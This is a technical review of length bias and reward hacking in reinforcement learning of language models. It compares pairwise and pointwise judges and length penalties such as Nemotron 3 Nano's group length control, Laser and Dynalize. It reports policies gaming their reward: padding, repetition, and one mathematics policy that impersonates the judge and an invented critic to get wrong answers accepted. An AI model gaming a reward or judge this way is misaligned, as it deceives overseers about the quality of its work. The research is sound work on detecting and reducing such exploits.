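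The average is over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and $P_{\text{better}}$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one. Training improves the policy if the judge does better than chance, with more weight on pairs that differ more. The proof uses no special property of quality, so the same formula holds for length $\ell$:

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|\ell-\ell'|\,\big(P_{\text{longer}}-\tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

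A judge that picks the better answer 80% of the time and the longer one 60% of the time, whatever the size of the difference, therefore makes answers both better and longer. Answers stop growing only if the judge picks the longer one no more than half the time, on this weighted average. If it picks the longer one more often than that only because longer answers are often better, the result is length inflation but not length gaming.

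### Why a small edge can be enough

A win share records only who won. *Rubric Curriculum RL* counts this as an advantage, since the judge has to put answers in order but doesn't need a consistent scale. It also means that a slight preference for length can have as much effect as a strong one. Take the four equally good answers from the GRPO example, with a small length bonus, and suppose that a pairwise judge always picks the answer with the higher bonus:

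| Length | Bonus | RLOO advantage from scores | Win share | RLOO advantage from win shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 200 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 1/3 | −0.22 |
| 300 | 0.15 | +0.03 | 2/3 | +0.22 |
| 400 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 1 | +0.67 |

With pointwise scores, RLOO and Dr. GRPO respond weakly to a weak bias because they don't divide by the group's standard deviation, but using win shares removes that protection. GRPO does divide by it, so its advantages in this group range from −1.34 to +1.34 with either pointwise scores or the pairwise judge.

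The effect depends on how decisive the judge is. If its verdicts followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the 400-token answer would beat the 100-token answer only 54% of the time, and its wins and losses would mostly cancel out over many groups. A judge that declared a tie would not favour longer answers.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* also argues that pairwise rewards are harder to exploit because the rival answers improve along with the policy, whereas an absolute score is a fixed target. But comparing against changing rivals may make length gaming worse, because a judge that favors longer answers still picks the longest one after every answer in the group has doubled in length. PAR's reward, by contrast, flattens out once an answer scores far above the fixed references.

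### Bias in pairwise and single-answer judging

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test how often four open language models, acting as judges, pick a winner on style alone.

The first used pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer, and asked the judge to choose again. A flip means the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. One kind of rewrite, which they call prolixity, made the answer wordier and its vocabulary more complex. In the single-answer version, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

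In the second experiment, the judges assessed only whether answers followed three formatting instructions, such as a set number of paragraphs. Automatic checks confirmed that both answers in each pair followed all three, so the correct verdict was a tie. In the prompts, the researchers told the judges to ignore length and allowed ties when comparing pairs. They also presented each pair in both orders.

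| Judge | Flips after wordier rewrite, single scores | Flips, pairs | Ties on equal answers, single scores | Ties, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 31.0% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | 39.0% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.0% | 35.5% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.0% | 35.2% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The larger judges were no more resistant to wordier rewrites than the smaller ones. Rewrites that made answers more assertive or more flattering had similar effects, flipping the verdict in about 35% of pairs and 9 to 10% of single-score comparisons.

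The flips alone are hard to interpret because the rewriting model was probably stronger than most of the models that wrote the original answers. Some rewrites may therefore have been real improvements, which a more sensitive judge would notice more often. The ties are better evidence of bias, because the pairwise judges nearly always chose a winner even when two answers were equally good by the stated criterion. When a judge does this, even a small preference can decide the result.

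A seven-point scale hides small differences and so produces many ties, while a learned reward model almost never produces one. The result therefore doesn't show that pairwise judges are more biased than the reward models of standard RLHF. Switching to a pairwise judge seems more likely to increase length bias if it replaces coarse scores, but could still reduce it if it replaces a learned reward model.

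### A pairwise reward on mathematics problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of reward in actual training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model supplies the reward. The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fixed judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The task was competition mathematics, so the researchers could check the judge's verdicts against known answers, which they did not use in training.

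In the main single-answer baseline, the judge read one solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking here as a decline in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{c - pa}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,a(1-a)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of solutions with a correct answer, $a$ the share that the judge accepts, and $c$ the share that are both correct and accepted. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. It falls if the policy learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

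This happened in the baseline, where the reward kept rising while the coefficient and the policy's accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. In one sample, the policy answers a counting problem incorrectly with $2^7 = 128$. It then restates this calculation many times, mixed with invented approval from the critic and the judge, and the real judge accepts it. The repetition adds no content, and it arose under a judge that saw one answer at a time. The researchers chose the sample, so it doesn't show how common such repetition was.

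Kenton and colleagues then tried a pairwise reward. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the one it judged better, which received 1 while the other received 0. They hoped the judge would be harder to fool with an incorrect solution if it also saw a correct one. Instead, the policy hacked the pairwise reward faster than the single-answer reward. They conclude that comparison trained the policy towards the judge's preferences more efficiently, but that these preferences depended on things other than correctness.

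The task made this likely. If 70% of solutions are correct, then at most

$$2\times 0.7\times 0.3 = 42\%$$

of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. The share is lower if some problems are harder than others, because solutions to the same problem are then more often all right or all wrong. In the remaining 58% or more, correctness can't decide the winner, but the judge still has to pick one. Style, confidence or length can then earn the full reward. When the judge assesses solutions separately, two correct ones can both get full marks.

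The experiment was preliminary. Neither the pairwise run nor its baseline held out any problems from training, and the baseline used seven votes instead of eight so that both runs needed the same number of judgements. The researchers didn't analyse the pairwise solutions in detail, so the faster hacking may have had nothing to do with length. Two essays or explanations also rarely tie as exactly as two correct answers to a mathematics problem. The result shows that comparing answers does not by itself protect against reward hacking, but it doesn't measure length gaming.

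### Critics that won by writing more

The paper by Kenton and colleagues is mainly about debate, which provides more direct evidence about length. One copy of the policy writes a solution and another writes a critique. The judge reads both and decides whether the answer is correct. If the solver's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$, so each gains only what the other loses.

In early experiments without word limits, the critiques grew substantially longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a larger penalty the further a critique went over the limit. The limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text for emphasis and occasionally dominated. The researchers think critics will exploit the judge unless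 something restricts them.

Long critiques still persuaded the judge, even though it had opposing texts and a clear question to answer. Competition may even have made the problem worse, since the critic gained from every additional way to persuade the judge. However, this setup doesn't test pairwise rewards, because a critique and a solution are not two rival answers.

With word limits, debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for the single-answer baseline and 77.3% for a policy trained on the known answers. The judge's correlation with the truth also stayed steady for much longer. Slower training may explain part of that stability, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. Still, a short critique can point out a specific fault, which a second answer doesn't do. In one example,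 the solver gives a minimum value that no positive numbers can reach, and the critic explains why in under 100 words.

### Less repetition in short stories

*Rubric Curriculum RL* has the best result for pairwise rewards on repetition. It trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, using Dr. GRPO for 1,300 steps. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, and each story's reward was its win share within a group of eight.

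The method also has a curriculum. The judge starts with one criterion, whether the story fits the prompt, and gains a new one every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward. The researchers expected changing criteria to be harder to exploit than a fixed set. They chose 100 steps because models trained on one criterion improved overall for about that long and then got worse, while still improving on that criterion.

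The main baseline used the same rubric but gave each story an absolute score. It raised the n-gram repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, whereas the full method lowered it to 7.52.

To separate the effects of the two components, the researchers trained versions with only one of them. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each version's stories to the starting model's on two benchmarks.

| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | N-gram repetition |
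|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all criteria at once | 57.5% | 61.1% | 13.58 |
| Absolute scores, curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% | no figure |
| Pairwise, all criteria at once | 69.6% | 68.2% | no figure |
| Pairwise, curriculum | 73.9% | 69.3% | 7.52 |

Pairwise rewards produced most of the improvement in win rate, adding 12 to 18 points on FictionBench and 7 to 8 on Creative Writing v3. The curriculum added at most about 4 points, which could easily be chance, since random orders of the criteria gave FictionBench results between 73.9% and 81.0%. The curriculum mattered more on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Absolute scores without a curriculum improved on the starting model by 8.3%, absolute scores with the curriculum by 13.4%, and the full method by 14.6%. The researchers suggest that comparisons add less there because medical criteria are easier to check.

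The effects of pairwise rewards and the curriculum on repetition can't be separated, because there are repetition scores only for the baseline and the full method. Entropy suggests that the curriculum mattered. It fell to 83% of its initial value within 300 steps with pairwise rewards but no curriculum, whereas it was still at 93% at the end of training with the full method. The paper links falling entropy to repetition in the baseline, so pairwise rewards alone might have reduced repetition less than the full method did, or not at all.

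A third difference complicates the comparison with the baseline. The full method's judge considers one criterion at a time, while the baseline judge combines all of them in one score. According to the paper's analysis, an overall verdict on two closely matched stories that weighs $K$ criteria equally carries only $1/K^2$ as much information about a single criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone, or 1/169 with 13 criteria. Clearer feedback on plot or dialogue might also have led to less repetitive stories.

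Because n-gram scores miss reworded repeats, a policy can learn to repeat itself in different words. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trained a model to write very long texts, penalized overlapping sentences and n-grams, but the model sometimes reached the required length by inserting slightly altered copies of earlier passages. *Rubric Curriculum RL* had no such penalty, so its policy had less incentive to reword repeats, but the n-gram score can't rule out that it did.

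The experiment provides little evidence about length, since stories could not exceed 1,024 tokens and the paper doesn't report how their average length changed. But human ratings suggest that the improvement was real. Three raters preferred the full method's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons, and they had no significant preference for its longer stories over its shorter ones.

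### Shorter answers in Writing-Zero

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on length in *Writing-Zero*. They trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without instruction training, mainly on Chinese writing tasks. Their judge writes a critique of two answers, then scores each from 0 to 10.

To save comparisons, the algorithm picks one answer at random from a group of 16 as a reference and compares the others with it. (Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano does so by comparing answers in a circle.) An answer that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. This is noisier than a full win share but ranks answers the same way on average, so a judge that favours length would still push the policy towards longer answers. The algorithm drops a group if the results are too one-sided, for example 13 wins and 3 losses. This limits the influence of a very unusual reference, but not of a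 small length bias in every group.

For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same base model using GRPO and a pointwise reward model. They measured total length and the length of redundant explanations, in which the model justifies or praises its own answer. The paper doesn't state the unit for these lengths.

| Model | Average length | Redundant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise reward model with GRPO | 1,872 | 417 |
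| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 |
| Their own fine-tuned writing model | 1,251 | 125 |

Writing-Zero's answers were 580 units shorter than the GRPO model's, and redundant explanation accounted for 359 units of the difference. A judge that compares answers should notice this kind of padding, because a claim to have met the request perfectly looks weak beside an answer that actually meets it.

However, the experiment can't establish that comparison was the cause, because the reward model and the algorithm changed together. The new judge also wrote out its reasoning, which the pointwise model did not. The GRPO run was a poor reference too, since its answers became unreadable gibberish early in training. It still scored 8.87 on the public test WritingBench, compared with 8.29 for Writing-Zero. Jia and colleagues think reward hacking inflated that score and rely on their own evaluation model, which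 gave Writing-Zero 3.84 and the GRPO run 2.83.

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the pointwise model on two sets of writing preferences, agreeing with the recorded choice 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8%. If it did prevent padding, its mistakes may have been harder to exploit rather than fewer. It may also have inherited some of the pointwise model's preferences, because Jia and colleagues used that model's scores to select the judge's training pairs.

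The paper's second comparison started from a fine-tuned writing model, which avoids the problem of a base model that collapses. People compared 166 pairs of answers and preferred the pairwise version in 28, the pointwise version in 18 and neither in 120. The lead of 28 to 18 could be due to chance, and the paper doesn't give answer lengths for these two models.

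## Penalising length and other exploits relative to the group

A judge that compares answers may still prefer the longer one. Without changing the judge, developers can reduce the reward for answers that are longer than others to the same prompt. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on a language model of that name, reports a 30% fall in verbosity with such a scheme. However, a similar penalty made solutions to mathematics problems too short, and in another experiment a length penalty left a model overconfident and less accurate. In a newer method, a language model looks for exploits, including padding, among high-scoring answers and writes a penalty for each exploit it finds.

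### A ring of comparisons

Nemotron 3 Nano has 31.6 billion parameters and can write out its reasoning before it answers. For the RLHF stage, NVIDIA used a judge based on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which it trained mostly on human preferences. The judge takes a conversation and two candidate answers, describes the answers' strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also rates the pair from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

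Each training step used 128 prompts with 16 answers each. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one only with the next, which took 16. Every answer appeared in two comparisons, once first and once second, and its base reward was the average of its two scores.

When two answers get the same helpfulness score, the ranking $s_r$ breaks the tie:

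$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

If both answers score 4 and the ranking is 3, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. Only a ranking of 3.5 would leave the scores tied, and rankings are whole numbers, so every tie ends with one answer at least a point ahead. A slight preference for the longer of two equally helpful answers would then count as much as a full point of helpfulness.

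### Growth in reasoning that the judge never saw

When NVIDIA trained on the base reward alone, responses quickly became longer. NVIDIA argues that this was different from reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the reasoning and the judge saw only the final answer. It compares the growth with that of DeepSeek-R1, which also used more computation for reasoning to get better rewards.

The argument shows only that the judge did not directly reward the length of reasoning it never saw. But GRPO reinforces the reasoning together with the answer that follows it. If answers score higher after longer reasoning, for whatever reason, training makes the reasoning longer. The extra reasoning might lead to better answers, or to answers that please the judge without being better.

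Habits can also develop in text the judge does not see, even though they earn no credit themselves. In a creative-writing experiment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* found that the share of reasoning traces naming the Reddit forum that supplied the prompts rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model did not score the reasoning.

NVIDIA also calls the additional reasoning redundant, noting that the prompts in RLHF datasets usually don't need much thought. If the extra reasoning was redundant, it did little to improve the answers, and the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 doesn't explain why the reasoning got longer. NVIDIA doesn't report whether longer reasoning went with higher scores, or how much of the growth was in the answers themselves. The growth was clearly length inflation, but we can't tell from this evidence whether any of it was length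 gaming.

### How the length adjustment works

NVIDIA's remedy, Group Relative Length Control, treats reasoning and answers separately. For the reasoning, each response first gets a weight between 0 for the longest in its group and 1 for the shortest:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_i = w_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j$$

The second formula subtracts the group's average weight, so the adjustments sum to zero. The same calculation for the answers gives a second set of weights, and the reward becomes

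$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

With four responses in place of 16, the adjustment for reasoning might look like this:

| Reasoning length | Weight | Centred weight | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.000 | +0.375 | +0.19 |
| 300 | 0.875 | +0.250 | +0.13 |
| 500 | 0.625 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | −0.625 | −0.31 |

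The group baseline would centre the weights anyway, but dividing by the range changes the result. The shortest response always gains half a point on the longest, so each extra token is penalised a tenth as much when the two are 8,000 tokens apart as when they are 800 apart. This supports NVIDIA's claim that the scheme avoids a bias against complex problems, at least when those problems produce a wide range of lengths. But when all 16 responses are nearly the same length, a difference of a few tokens changes the reward by half a point.

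The adjustment could still be too weak to offset a judge's bias toward longer answers. If all the answers in a group are equally helpful but the judge narrowly prefers the longer one in every comparison, the longest answer gains half a point and the shortest loses half a point. The answer-length adjustment makes up only half of that one-point gap.

The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer each get a further bonus of 0.5 if their base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. NVIDIA says this keeps the model from learning to write short but poor answers. However, the condition applies only to the bonus, and the main adjustment rewards brevity at any level of quality. The threshold is also relative to the group, so if all 16 answers are equally bad, they all meet it and the shortest one gets the bonus.

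NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. The length control is the most likely cause, because length had been growing rapidly without it. But NVIDIA doesn't define verbosity or describe a matching run without the length control, so it's unclear how much the adjustment and the bonus each contributed, or whether the answers became shorter as well as the reasoning.

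### The Kimi k1.5 penalty

The developers of Kimi k1.5, an earlier reasoning model, used a similar measure of length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, give the term that it adds to the reward as

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 - \dfrac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}} & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2ex] \min\!\left(0,\; 0.5 - \dfrac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}\right) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

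For right answers, this equals NVIDIA's weight minus 0.5. Wrong answers can't gain from being short, but they lose up to half a point for being long.

Liu and colleagues use a basic reward of 1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Adding Kimi's term gives these totals:

| | Shortest in the group | Longest in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer | −0.5 | −1.0 |

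A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, but the policy can still gain by giving shorter, less accurate answers. If it is right 80% of the time when it writes the longest answer in the group, its expected reward is $0.8\times0.5-0.2\times1.0=0.2$. The shortest answer earns the same on average if it is right only 35% of the time, since $0.35\times1.5-0.65\times0.5=0.2$. Above 35% accuracy, the shortest answer earns more on average, even if most of those answers are wrong.

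The collapse that Li, Lou and colleagues reported with Kimi's penalty may have had the same cause as the one in Yu's experiment, because the penalty also favours short answers when every answer in a group is wrong. Collapse isn't inevitable, since Kimi k1.5 itself was trained with the penalty and didn't collapse.

### Answers that are too short

Liu and colleagues expected Kimi's penalty to encourage this kind of gaming, but they tested a milder relative of it called Efficient Reasoning. This penalty applies only to right answers and compares each one with the average length of the right answers in its group:

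$$S_i = -\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the standard deviation of their lengths and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO and eight answers per problem. Early in training, the total reward rose while accuracy on the training problems fell. The policy had learned to get the brevity reward by giving answers that were too short, particularly on simpler questions.

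The table shows accuracy in per cent, with average tokens in brackets. Truncation means cutting off answers at a limit during training and counting them as wrong.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 (5,042) | 28.9 (15,956) |
| Group penalty, $\alpha=0.4$ | 74.6 (1,069) | 25.0 (4,747) |
| Group penalty, $\alpha=0.2$ | 78.1 (1,135) | 28.1 (5,628) |
| Group penalty, $\alpha=0.1$ | 77.0 (1,228) | 29.0 (6,301) |
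| Group penalty, $\alpha=0.05$ | 74.4 (1,193) | 30.2 (4,839) |
| Truncation at 4,096 tokens | 77.7 (1,054) | 19.2 (2,481) |
| Laser, target 8,192 | 85.6 (2,736) | 31.5 (6,589) |
| Laser-D, minimum target 4,096 | 84.2 (1,872) | 34.2 (5,750) |

With the group penalty, accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points on MATH-500, the easier test, and changed less on AIME. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 3 points on MATH-500 and 5 on AIME.

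The weakest penalty hurt performance on MATH-500 as much as a penalty eight times as strong. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would explain this, because it cancels $\alpha$ whenever all eight answers are right, which often happens on easy problems.

However, truncation at 4,096 tokens led to about the same accuracy and length on MATH-500. Some of the accuracy loss could therefore come from the answers being that short, whatever method shortens them, rather than from comparing lengths within the group.

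Liu and colleagues' Laser method gives a right answer an extra half point if it stays within a target length. Shortening the answer further earns nothing, so there is no reason to compete with the other answers on length. Laser-D also adjusts the target to the problem's difficulty, which it estimates from the share of right answers in the group. An easy problem's target only has to be long enough for about one response in six, while a hard problem's has to be long enough for all of them. Here, the length of the other answers no longer affects the reward directly.

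The shorter solutions also contained less redundant rechecking. As training with Laser-DE, a variant of Laser-D, shortened solutions to AIME problems, the share of reasoning steps that GPT-4.1-mini classified as backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10%. The shares classified as verification and as dividing a problem into smaller goals stayed about the same or rose slightly. Before training, the model repeatedly rechecked its answer to the question "1+1=?", while the Laser-D version answered directly. These results don't measure repeated text, but they suggest that length control can remove repetitive reasoning without removing all checks.

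### When shorter answers become overconfident

In mathematics, a check against the known solution reveals when answers have become too short. For open-ended questions, the damage can be harder to see. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested what else changes when training penalises length. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps using GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model, with the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\ell(y)}{100}$$

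where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\lambda$ was 0, 4 or 8. The researchers ran each setting with four random seeds. The charge per token is fixed, but the group baseline makes its effect relative to the group's average length.

| Measure | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
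| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the probability that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With the penalty, answers became 17% shorter, but the model was more confident, its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right, and it got far more of the open-ended factual questions in TriviaQA wrong. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

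Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. A measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not change significantly either.

The paper describes these results as optimisation pressure moving from one bias to another. Its mathematics supports a slightly different explanation. In a simplified model, where the traits of answers follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them, removing a weight $g$ on length changes the average of any other trait $\phi$ by

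$$\Delta_\phi = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\phi,\ell)$$

Here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient and the covariance is over the starting model's answers. A length penalty makes hedged answers rarer if they tend to be longer, and the same is true of accurate answers. The formula has no term for how much the other trait affects the reward model's score, so answers could become more confident even if confidence had no effect on that score.

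The formula doesn't fit everything the researchers found. They examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty should therefore have made sycophancy more common, but it didn't in the GRPO runs. This may be because the Reddit analysis and the GRPO runs measured sycophancy differently.

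The penalty was also very large. At $\lambda=8$, an answer gained 8 points over one that was 100 tokens longer. In a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, an 8-point lead corresponds to a predicted probability of more than 99.9% that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring answer. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the Skywork reward models' scores had little correlation with length among answers to the same prompt, so there may have been little bias to correct. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious harm, but it doesn't show that milder penalties, such as NVIDIA's, do.

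Tests of a reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reveal such side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that such a test can give identical results for a correction that works, one that replaces one bias with another, and one that lowers quality, because their effects depend on which answers the trained policy writes. It recommends measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy after training. None of the 30 published corrections it surveyed came with all the evidence needed to rule out a replacement bias, although 12 showed better results from the trained policy.

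### Penalties that change during training

A fixed penalty may not be enough if removing one exploit can expose another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) introduces Dynalize, which adds penalties as the policy changes. Every five training steps, Dynalize gives 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 groups, to a large language model, GLM 5.2, along with each answer's reward score and whether that score is above or below its group's average. The model's task is to find flaws in the higher-scored answers that the lower-scored ones lack, and to describe each flaw so that a judge could recognise it in a single answer.

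A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two groups, and a second check rejects it if an active penalty already covers the same behaviour. Each round adds at most one. A smaller model then checks every training answer against the active list, and the reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j\in\mathcal B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $\mathcal B_t$ is the list at step $t$ and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise. The method drops a penalty once none of the answers sampled in a step trigger it.

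The group baseline cancels any penalty that all 16 answers share, so a new penalty works only while some answers still avoid the fault.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. For each task, they used a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on human preferences, and GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They evaluated counselling on MindEval, which is scored from 1 to 6, and story writing on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored up to 100.

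| | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the proxy reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, which is reward hacking. Dynalize ended with lower proxy rewards and better benchmark scores. Its benchmark scores also fell after peaking, but by less than half as much. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged both benchmarks, so it may have favoured answers that met its own criteria. Two other judges found similar or larger gains on the counselling conversations, so this bias is less likely to be the main explanation for those gains.

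At least 12 of the 20 penalties for counselling are for added length, such as restating the patient's words for several sentences or explaining why an exercise works. The list for stories includes excessive length, repeated plot and overlong epilogues. But these lists aren't independent evidence of how common length gaming was, because the instructions to GLM 5.2 gave length inflation as the first example of a typical exploit.

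In one example, a patient says that irritation "kinda took over". The reply from the policy trained on the reward model alone recaps the patient's week, mentions a family brunch planned for that morning and lists three ways to handle it. The reply from the Dynalize policy is a question about what the patient did, said or felt as the irritation built up. Dynalize's largest gain on MindEval was in the category that covers natural language, repeated phrases and formulaic structure, where it scored 3.66 near the end of training, compared with 2.52 for the policy trained on the reward model alone.

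Much of the repetition was across answers rather than within them. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories eventually contained the word "galactic". A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect this, and neither can measures of repetition within a single text.

The researchers also tried to correct the counselling reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs in which a high-scoring reply with none of the listed faults beat a reply with at least one. Test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. The policy trained on the new reward model still hacked it, mostly in new ways. This resembles what *Reward Bias Substitution* predicts, although the new exploits might have been available all along.

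The paper's only baseline for Dynalize is training on the reward model alone. Since so many of the penalties are for padding, a simple penalty on length relative to the group might have produced part of the gain with much less compute, because it doesn't need a judge to check every answer.
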